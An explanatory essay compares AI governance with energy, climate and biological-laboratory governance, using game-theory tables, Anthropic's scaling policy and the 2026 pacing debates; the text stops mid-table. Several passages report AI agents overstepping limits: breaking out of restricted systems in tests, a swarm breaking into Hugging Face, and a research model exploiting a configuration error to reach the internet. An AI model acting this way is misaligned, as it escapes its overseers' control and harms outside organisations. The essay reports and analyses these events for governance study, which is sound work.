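# Governing AI compared with governing energy and climate change: what transfers and where the comparison breaks

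## What is being compared, and how can an analogy be tested?

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the laws, standards, treaties and company practices that steer how people build and use AI systems. The field is young, and its writers borrow from older ones, including energy regulation and climate policy. These comparisons are attractive because generating power, burning fuel and building AI are all valuable activities that involve many actors and harm some people who had no say in them. Economists call such harm an externality, a term for any cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Examples include the illness that smoke from a coal plant causes in a town downwind, and the damage when a criminal uses a company's AI model to break into a hospital's computers.

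Energy policy and climate policy overlap, since burning coal, oil and gas produces most of the emissions that warm the planet, but they deal with different problems. Energy is a sector. Society wants electricity, and governments attach rules to it at many points. In the United States, as *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) explains, a federal commission oversees wholesale power markets and transmission planning, while state commissions regulate utilities and retail prices. Nobody in that arrangement wants the industry to stop. Climate change, by contrast, is a problem of collective restraint. Every country gains if all of them cut emissions, and each is tempted to leave the cutting to the rest. The temptation is to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without restraining oneself: a country that keeps its coal plants open while its neighbours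 close theirs gets the same milder climate. (Biological laboratories differ from both, because their staff contain a listed germ in a known room, under precautions that come in graded biosafety levels.)

AI raises questions of both kinds. Sector questions include whether a hospital may use an AI system to read scans and who checks the system. A collective question is whether rival companies and states will hold back from training more capable models until they know how to control them. Mixing the two kinds produces disagreements that may not be real. For example, an article in The Spectator Australia uses the history of electricity to argue against a single set of national or international rules for AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI as a global commons, a resource that everyone shares, and calls for coordinated intervention across social,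 planetary and safety concerns. The article's argument is most plausible for the uses of AI and the paper's for the race to build it, so a reader could accept much of both.

### A short climate chronology

In 1988 two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the published science for governments. Its effect on what governments do is disputed. In 1992 countries adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which committed them to a general aim and began the yearly climate conferences. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding targets for their emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country set its own target. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, reports that most countries have missed their targets and blames the lack of enforcement and the freedom to withdraw.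 *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that 2024 was the first full year to exceed 1.5°C of warming, the more ambitious of the two Paris limits.

The Montréal Protocol of 1987 also comes up often in these discussions, although it concerns a different hazard, the destruction of the ozone layer. It restricted the chemicals responsible, and it succeeded.

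### How developers train, release and sell AI models

A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Chips run the network over a vast stock of text, code and images, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the material slightly better. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. All of this takes compute, the processing power that trains or runs AI systems. Engineers measure it in arithmetical operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours, so 1,000 chips running for a day supply 24,000 chip-hours. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models. They mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and withdraw a model. Other developers publish the weights, and nobody can recall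 the copies. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter these open-weight models, such as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Customers find uses that the developer may never have planned. The same model can draft letters, write software or, with access to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what

Writers on AI often cite climate change as a warning. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* lists three obstacles to governing AI: power has moved from public to private hands, states fear that strict rules will drive innovation abroad, and global processes for solving collective problems work badly, with the climate crisis as the prime example. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) compares the AI summit of February 2025 with the UN climate conferences, whose best-known agreement has not averted warming.

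Other writers look for policy instruments to copy, as Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* does. Some reject the comparison. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected that talk of AI as an existential threat on the scale of nuclear weapons and climate change was distorting the debate about regulation. The Ethics Centre argues that the evidence is stronger for climate change than for AI risk, because thermometers, satellites and ice cores record the warming, and decades of mature science and a set of international institutions support the measurements.

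Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, aims instead to forecast. His chapter describes four existing regimes along five dimensions and then looks for each of them in AI policy.

| | Aviation | Climate change | Organic food | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | High, with local implementation | Low, with shared responsibility | Mostly low, with some common logos | Very low |
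| Monitoring and enforcement | Robust and costly | More monitoring than enforcement | Little monitoring, uneven enforcement | Open code, no formal enforcement |
| Change in the rules | Occasional updates to a lasting base | Frequent, with new targets and technology | Still adapting | Continuous |
| Leadership | Governments, with industry | States, civil society and industry | Mostly private firms | Technical experts |
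| Social scope | Mainly safety | Emissions, plus wider aims | Animals, health, environment | Broad |

Schiff finds climate change the closest match to AI on centralisation, since countries agree on high-level principles and each then settles the details for itself. He finds a mixture on monitoring, with strict testing and large fines as in aviation, but also private auditors with conflicts of interest as in organic food. The similarity to climate is therefore in how governments have organised themselves so far, which gives no reason to think that the arrangement suits the hazard. Schiff expects the weaknesses of the climate regime (flexible targets, minimal enforcement, a poor deal for low-income countries) to hinder AI policy too. He also acknowledges that AI changes so fast that precedent may be of little use.

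*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares four technologies, namely nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them chiefly because influential people were already proposing to apply parts of their governance to AI. He did not include the energy sector or climate change. He compares the four on whether they pose security or safety risks, have both civilian and military uses, present high barriers to newcomers, and involve physical assets that someone can control.

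Vermeer's answer depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, parts of nuclear governance may fit. If the risks are minimal, the Internet is the better model, with governments paying for early research and leaving standards to private bodies. If AI is both cheap to develop and dangerous, he looks to genetic engineering. Researchers in that field voluntarily halted certain experiments in the 1970s, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on restrictions for resuming the work. A later call for a moratorium on editing human embryos split scientists because the ethical questions were harder and the commercial stakes higher.

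Schiff's and Vermeer's criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same comparison. For example, a country could copy all the institutions of climate policy and still face a technology with none of the properties that shaped those institutions.

### A test in three steps

Overall similarity is a poor guide, partly because it depends on what AI is compared with. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls AI development "diffuse" because, unlike nuclear weapons, it spans tens of firms and countries. *Notes from the other existential risk* finds AI concentrated, since a handful of frontier labs and a dozen or two states matter, compared with billions of emitters. Both descriptions are fair, but neither supports a policy conclusion until someone specifies a rule and how small the number of actors must be for it to work.

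A better procedure has three steps:

1. Name the mechanism by which an instrument worked in its own field.
2. Name the conditions that the mechanism needed.
3. Check whether AI meets them.

Vermeer's history of encryption gives a worked example. For about two decades, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Officials reviewed products before export and refused those above a certain strength, unless the product reserved a decryption key for authorised requests. This mechanism, blocking exports, could work only if the product could not travel by other routes and foreign firms could not supply it. Encryption is mathematics and software, so it did not meet these conditions. Determined users obtained it anyway, and there is some evidence that American firms lost market share to foreign rivals. Within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996, the government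 had dismantled most of the controls.

For AI, the third step gives different results for chips and published weights. Advanced chips are physical goods with a concentrated supply chain, so border controls have something physical to intercept. Published weights are files, so a rule against exporting them would run into the same trouble as the encryption rules. Asking only whether AI in general is "like encryption" would have hidden this difference.

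Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) partly does this. Microsoft, which sells AI and so has a stake in the answer, held a workshop with experts on the international bodies for aviation, particle physics, nuclear energy, climate science and finance. It concluded that the focus should be less on which institution fits AI best and more on which functions AI needs, such as setting standards or building scientific consensus. This helps identify the mechanism, but the conditions must be examined separately, because a body can have the right function and lack the members, money or evidence to perform it.

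### What a failed analogy can teach

An instrument that fails the third step is still worth studying. The best evidence is the nuclear comparison, which has a far larger literature than the climate one and many opponents. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it conceptually flawed, especially because AI is a general-purpose technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She acknowledges that nuclear materials are physical while AI is largely software, that private companies lead AI development where states led the bomb, and that nothing has produced agreement about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. But she finds that authors use the comparison in three ways that do not depend on close similarity.

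The nuclear comparison supplies concepts for governing AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states refrain from a bid for dominance in AI because the others could sabotage it. The comparison also supplies warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and AI proposals that lock in one country's lead are likely to be rejected for the same reason. Finally, comparably drastic ideas about AI are easier to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed giving up a monopoly on the bomb.

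Sometimes an analogy is useful because of where it fails. The International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor nuclear material because it is tangible, but software gives inspectors much less to monitor. Researchers who examined this difference turned to chips as something inspectors could monitor instead. The match is still loose, because chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium, and because the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

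Hatz's sample limits what her review can show. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, which favours authors who already considered the comparison worthwhile. The review shows that researchers can get ideas from a poor match, but not how many of those ideas are good. That is hard to test because nuclear history, like climate history, happened only once.

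### Do climate parallels give AI policy anything to act on?

That question came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. In *What AI governance can learn from climate*, Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team on AI safety governance at Arcadia Impact, argued that people working on AI governance ignore lessons from climate policy about systemic risk, precaution and lock-in, where past investment and habit make a course hard to abandon. In her longer essay, *Governing the Unprecedented*, she adds free riding, misaligned incentives and political inertia to the problems the two fields share, and warns that AI may compress decades of risk into a few rounds of training.

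A reader who works on climate replied that many of the parallels were true but offered little to act on, and that they seemed more like evidence that people act unwisely on fast-moving, politicised problems.

Schwab conceded that the article was "more diagnostic", partly because she had also written it for climate readers, and offered three lessons. First, governments should make capability thresholds a legal condition for deployment, building on the tests that the evaluation group METR runs before models are released. She argues that the Montréal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators, but admits that the pace of AI development has made such benchmarks hard to set. Second, treaties should penalize withdrawal through market access or liability, as Montréal did with trade measures against non-signatories and Paris did not. Third, campaigners should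 use political channels that climate groups have spent decades building.

The objection to the original post was fair, and the reply partly answers it. The advice about channels is sensible, but it would suit almost any cause, so it doesn't depend on AI resembling climate change. The other two lessons do name a mechanism, but they are weak at the second step because accounts of why the treaty succeeded differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits Montréal's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. If that account is right, measurable indicators alone would not have made the treaty succeed, and a threshold for AI would also need an alternative for developers to switch to when a model fails it. Exit costs are also limited, because the threat of losing market access only works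 on a country that needs the market.

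## Is AI risk the same kind of collective problem as global warming?

Whether a treaty needs penalties or measurable thresholds depends on why the parties don't restrain themselves without one. Economists have a standard explanation for why countries fail to limit warming on their own. It fits some AI harms well, but fits others only under certain conditions.

### Why each country cuts too little

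Suppose N identical countries burn fuel. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does total harm h, spread equally among them, so the country that emits it bears only h/N. Each country puts its first tonnes to the most valuable uses, so its marginal benefit, the gain from one more tonne, falls as its emissions rise. A country acting only in its own interest emits until its marginal benefit falls to h/N. The group would do best if each country stopped earlier, when its marginal benefit equals h.

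Suppose each tonne of emissions does $100 of harm, spread equally across 100 countries, and each country counts only its own $1 share. Suppose also that emitting another tonne is worth $200 to a country, minus $1 for every million tonnes it already emits. A country that ignored the climate would emit 200 million tonnes, and one that counted its own share of the harm would emit 199 million. The best level for the group is 100 million tonnes each, so self-interest leads each country to cut 1 million tonnes when the best cut is 100 million.

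The table shows one country's net gain in millions of dollars, calculated as its benefit from burning fuel minus its share of the harm from everyone's emissions.

| | The other 99 emit 100 million tonnes each | The other 99 emit 199 million tonnes each |
|---|---|---|
| This country emits 100 million tonnes | 5,000 | −4,801 |
| This country emits 199 million tonnes | 9,900.5 | 99.5 |

Every country is far better off at 5,000 than at 99.5. But emitting the larger amount raises a country's payoff by 4,900.5 in both columns, so it gains by free riding even when it knows that all the others have kept their word. Promises can't fix this, so something such as a tax or a trade penalty has to change the payoffs.

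### Three ways in which efforts combine

The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who did not help provide them, by how separate efforts combine. Climate protection depends on total effort, since a tonne of emissions avoided in Chile counts as much as one avoided in Poland. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because it was not complete until the last country had eliminated the virus. Deflecting an asteroid would take a single best effort, because one successful mission would protect the whole planet even if most countries did nothing.

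Some AI safety work is of the asteroid kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects other companies to adopt technical safety methods once somebody publishes them. A small case of this occurred in 2026, when OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its own restricted systems. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. OpenAI disclosed it, and Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions. One company paid for the search and anyone can have the repair. Free riding does little damage to goods like this as long as one actor has enough at stake to do the work. (Users still have to install the update, so total effort comes back in at the end.)

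No single beneficial action would eliminate most of the harms people worry about from AI. They are either cumulative harms, which grow with everyone's activity, or single-source harms, which one actor's failure can cause alone.

### Job losses and gradual disempowerment

When a firm replaces a clerk with an AI system, it saves the salary. The clerk loses an income, nearby shops lose a customer, and the state loses tax revenue and may pay benefits. The effect on the economy is trivial for one replacement but might not be for several million. Economists wouldn't count the whole loss as an externality, since customers gain from lower prices and the clerk may find other work. But the costs that fall on outsiders grow with the number of replacements, and no employer has much reason to consider them.

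A larger version of the same worry concerns political and economic influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their societies without any rogue system or sudden jump in capability. They start from the claim that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Voters and consumers steer these systems on purpose, but workers also steer them just by being indispensable, and this is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent. The process then goes roughly as follows:

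1. A firm gives work to AI systems because they are cheaper, and later gives them decisions too, because human checks are slow. Competitors that insist on strict oversight lose business.
2. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon supply, which makes the next replacement easier.
3. Labour's share of income falls. In the United States it has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so households direct most of what the economy makes. With less income, they direct less of it.
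4. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from citizens' work, and so have less reason to give citizens a say.
5. Companies that have grown rich on AI use the money to shape policy and public opinion in favour of further adoption.

Each firm's decision to adopt AI can make sense for that firm while slightly reducing everyone's influence. This is the h/N problem with millions of firms instead of 100 countries. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder result from a severe one. In the milder result, people stay prosperous through share ownership or a basic income but no longer decide much. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. The milder result would be hard to organise against because incomes might be rising at the same time.

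The argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms, and nobody has measured how much influence a given adoption removes. Unlike h in the climate example, the harm per adoption is unlikely to stay constant, because the steps reinforce one another and late adoptions could do much more damage than early ones. Competition also drives adoption from the first step, since a firm that abstains loses ground to those that adopt, and the climate table includes no similar pressure.

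### Accidents and misuse

A catastrophic accident or attack sounds like a weakest-link problem, given that one failure is enough. Whether it really is one depends on the probabilities. Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe in some period. If the developers' failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here 1 − pᵢ is the chance that developer i avoids failure, and ∏ means multiplying these chances across all developers. The product is the chance that every developer avoids failure, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one fails. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

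| Individual risks | Sum of the risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers at 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 5% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Small independent risks nearly add up. The sum is slightly too high only because it counts the rare cases in which two or more developers fail more than once. If any one of the ten developers at 1% eliminated its own risk, the total would fall by about 0.9 percentage points. In this respect, risk behaves much like carbon. Each developer's care therefore still matters, even though one failure is enough to cause the harm.

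This changes when one developer's risk dominates. With one developer at 5%, even unlimited spending by the nine careful ones could lower the total only from 5.9% to 5%. The careless one could lower it to 1.9% by returning to its original 1%. A rule that makes the average developer safer therefore does little unless it reaches the worst one. The careless developer also roughly tripled the danger to everyone by acting alone, whereas no single country could triple the world's emissions.

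Independence is a strong assumption. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Firms that train models in similar ways may well produce similar faults. In the extreme case, one shared hazard, such as a newly discovered software flaw, hits every developer at once, and those with inadequate defences fail. P is then the largest of the individual risks. Ten developers at 1% pose a joint risk of 1%, and when their risks differ, this is a true weakest-link problem, in which only the effort of the riskiest developer counts. Real developers presumably lie somewhere between this case and full independence, so the more faults they share, the worse the climate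 model fits.

### How a race differs from free riding

In the climate example, each country's best choice was the same whatever the others did, but competition between AI developers may not work that way. In another example with invented payoffs, two developers each earn 50 if both are cautious. If one rushes, it earns 60 and the cautious one earns 10, because customers, investors and staff move to the better model. If both rush, each earns 40, because they spend more to win the same customers. Each developer that rushes also adds an accident risk that reduces each developer's payoff by 15.

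| | The rival is cautious | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This developer is cautious | 50 | −5 |
| This developer rushes | 45 | 10 |

Against a cautious rival, rushing pays 5 less than caution. Against a rival that rushes, it pays 15 more. The rival's progress has taken away the reward for caution, whereas a neighbour's emissions make a country poorer without making its own emissions any more profitable. (Climate policy has a little of this too, because steelmakers in different countries compete on energy costs.)

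In the developers' table, both developers rush if each expects the other to rush, and both hold back if each is confident that the other is holding back. Both outcomes are stable, and the second needs no penalty to sustain it. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and good verification might solve it. Verification alone would not solve the climate example, where a country gains by cheating even when its 99 partners are all honest.

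This result depends heavily on the assumption that a developer that rushes alone could earn 60. If it could earn 80, its payoff from rushing against a cautious rival would be 65, and each developer would be in the free rider's position, where rushing is the better choice whatever the other does. The main reason to fear this is that a lead in AI may compound. Amodei says that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The company with the best model would then also have the best tool for making the next one. So the case for relying on verification gets weaker as AI research becomes more automated. The payoffs also cover only the two developers, so an outcome that is stable and cautious by their standards could still be too risky for the public.

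### Can one firm slow down alone?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories wrote that both companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* turned this into the stronger claim that no single company or country can slow things down alone.

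The signatories' personal comments show that they don't all have the same problem in mind. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, thinks it is by default in the interest of each company and country to accelerate as hard as possible, even if humanity would be better off otherwise. He is describing a free-rider problem. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, and hoped that the companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. This makes most sense if they face an assurance problem. Danny Sawyer of Google doubted that deliberate pacing would do more good than harm, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

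The companies themselves responded favorably. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI told CNN it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Within months, two companies paused, which required a sacrifice that such statements do not.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails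 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

So a leading firm can stop for days or weeks and survive, and The Decoder's version of the claim is too strong. But the pauses were not trivial. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap, and 11 days is about an eighth. Anthropic lost somewhat less time than the headline figure suggests, because its smaller-scale research continued and, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes, will make up part of the lost time.

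The collective-action model of climate change predicts some restraint, because each actor holds back as far as its own share of the harm justifies. Both pauses fit that prediction, since each benefited the company that made it. OpenAI repaired holes in its own systems while it was informing more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic had an interest in protecting its model weights, which are among its most valuable property. The work on alignment is more plausibly restraint for other people's benefit, though customers will also pay for a model that follows instructions.

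Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Its chief executive, Amodei, proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days in legislation that would bind every frontier company, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is thus willing to wait alone for roughly a fifth of the time he thinks all companies should wait together. The trial is a first step and the wait may lengthen, but a gap between private and collective restraint is what we would expect under the collective-action model.

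A unilateral pause would achieve more if rivals copied it. Amodei believes that rivals often copy good practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Events in 2026 give this some support. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. So far, rivals have been less ready to copy delay. Within hours of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, rather than a matching delay.

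The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the companies have not given the evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. His deeper objection is that Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that others will imitate its safety practices, but doing so gives them a reason to race. In the developers' table, this turns the cautious rival into one that rushes. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but defends the strategy by pointing to Anthropic's record.

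Others doubt the motive. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace, and Just Security suspects that large companies seek regulation partly to raise their competitors' costs. Such motives could explain enthusiasm for rules, but they explain a voluntary delay less well, because a delay gives up some of the lead that the rules would protect. Still, the pauses are limited evidence, because a company in third place may not have the leader's spare time.

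Governments are also racing each other. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he insists that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States. Neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development. Yet Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a Western slowdown to endanger the American lead, and thezvi also believes that the lead leaves room for caution. If they are right, the United States has more room to slow down than any single American company does, and competition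 with China is a weaker excuse for haste than competition among American companies.

### How many actors have to agree?

Nearly 200 countries take part in climate talks, but a few of them produce much of the pollution. China emits somewhat under a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and the United States emits about an eighth. Computing power for AI is far more concentrated. According to a UN scientific panel, as summarised by UN News (2026), 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. Companies from these two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The two governments could therefore regulate about 90% of this computing capacity, compared with less than half of fossil emissions.

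Having fewer producers makes it easier to strike a bargain and notice cheating, but it doesn't by itself make them care more about harm to outsiders. In the climate example, the same 100 countries emit and suffer, so if there were only two countries, each would bear half the harm and would restrain its emissions much more. AI can have two main producers while putting people everywhere at risk. If a catastrophe struck people evenly, the United States, with about 4% of the world's population, would bear about 4% of the harm however many of the chips it owned, and the owners of a single company would bear far less.

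Shares of compute are also a poor guide to shares of harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so negotiators can tell from a country's share of emissions how much of the problem it could solve. But a developer with 1% of the world's compute and bad security could account for most of the accident risk. Job losses and gradual disempowerment depend mainly on the people and businesses that adopt AI, and they are everywhere. The National reports the UN panel's finding that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might slow the training of new frontier models, but businesses around the world could go on replacing staff with the models they already have.

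## How does biological laboratory security work, and which parts of AI does it fit?

A biological laboratory, like a frontier AI developer, can cause a catastrophe through its own failure alone, because one escaped germ can start an outbreak. Laboratories guard against this through containment, which means using rules on buildings, procedures and staff to keep a hazard inside a controlled place. AI developers have openly copied this approach, and it suits some of their work.

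### How a laboratory chooses its precautions

Laboratory security has two aims. Biosafety protects people from accidents with germs, while biosecurity protects germs from people who might steal or misuse them. For biosafety, American laboratories rely on CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health first published in 1984. It recommends a risk assessment in six steps:

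1. Staff identify what the germ can do, including how easily it infects people, how it spreads and how ill it makes them.
2. They identify the hazards of the planned work. Spinning a live culture in a centrifuge can throw droplets into the air, for example.
3. They choose a biosafety level from 1 to 4, which determines the precautions.
4. They consult a biosafety professional or an expert committee.
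5. They check that everyone involved can carry out the procedures safely.
6. They keep reviewing the precautions as the work continues.

| Biosafety level | Example | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing and an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that could create droplets |
| 3 | Cultures of tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows inward |
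| 4 | Ebola virus | Suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, and an isolated zone with a shower at the exit |

The required biosafety level depends on the work as well as the germ. Technicians can handle some samples from tuberculosis patients at level 2, but need level 3 to grow the bacteria. When there is too little evidence about a germ, the manual recommends precautions that may turn out to be unnecessary.

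### Which rules are binding, and who inspects?

More than 200 experts contributed to the current edition of the manual, which CDC describes as advisory while acknowledging that some people use it as a regulation. No national inspectorate enforces the manual across all laboratories, so an institution's own biosafety officers do much of the checking.

Binding rules cover a list of germs and toxins known as select agents. Congress passed two statutes on them in 2002, the year after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. Under these laws, the Federal Select Agent Program oversees the possession, use and transfer of these agents. CDC runs the program jointly with the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). A laboratory must register before it holds a listed agent, and can face civil or criminal penalties if it doesn't.

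The two agencies also carry out the inspections. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported 196 inspections in 2024, of which CDC made 119, APHIS made 24 and the two made 53 together. The program denied 18 people access to listed agents that year. It must also report thefts, losses and releases to Congress every year, as it did for 2020 in its *Report to Congress* (2021).

The list and the biosafety levels are based on different criteria. Anthrax is on the list because it would make a good weapon, although it hardly ever spreads from person to person. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and growing it calls for level 3, but it isn't on the list.

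### What containment depends on

Containment works as well as it does because dangerous germs usually meet five conditions. Scientists have normally identified and listed the germ before a laboratory receives it, so staff know what they are handling. It is kept in a known place, where engineers can put filters and locks around it. Few organisations have a licence to hold it, so inspectors can visit them. There is little commercial pressure to release it, because a company can sell a vaccine while keeping the virus contained. Experts broadly agree on how to measure the danger, since they have seen how people catch the disease and how many of them die.

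### What Anthropic borrowed, and what it has dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published a Responsible Scaling Policy based on AI Safety Levels, which were loosely modelled on biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the company's models at the time, which could supply some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic left level 4 and above to be defined later. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities were advancing faster than its safety precautions.

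The containment rules in Anthropic's policy dealt with the danger of merely possessing a model, which someone might steal or which might escape during internal use. The deployment rules dealt with what customers and staff might do with it. A laboratory doesn't need deployment rules because it doesn't offer its germs to the public. Anthropic also acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, whereas its own higher levels covered systems that nobody had built.

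Other developers followed, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 more companies with similar frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026 but kept the level 3 safeguards it had introduced in May 2025. These include classifiers (programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content), restrictions on who may use a model without the classifiers, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also still has capability thresholds. A model crosses one if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

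The rewritten policy dropped the series of increasingly strict levels for future models and the general promise to pause. Anthropic now recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. It doesn't promise to follow all of its recommendations if rivals don't. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delay in two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. That commitment lasts only while the company believes its lead is significant. The second is when all its competitors at that level can already make a strong case for safety and Anthropic needs time to match them. The company can still delay for other reasons, as it did when it postponed its next model.

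The reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for these changes largely match the conditions that laboratories meet and AI does not. There was no agreed measure of danger. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. There was also commercial pressure, since a company that paused alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Model weights were hard to secure even in a known place. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard that would protect them against the most capable states, and judged it "currently not possible".

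Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger. The company itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A laboratory can't avoid level 4 requirements by deciding for itself that its sample isn't Ebola. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think that openness about limits was better than a promise the company probably wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports. The access it promised to outside evaluators in September 2026 may help, but those evaluators don't have the legal powers of a select agent inspector.

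### Four stages of an AI model's life

Anthropic's difficulties don't show that containment is useless for AI, because the conditions hold better at some stages than at others.

| Condition | Training | Storage of weights | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
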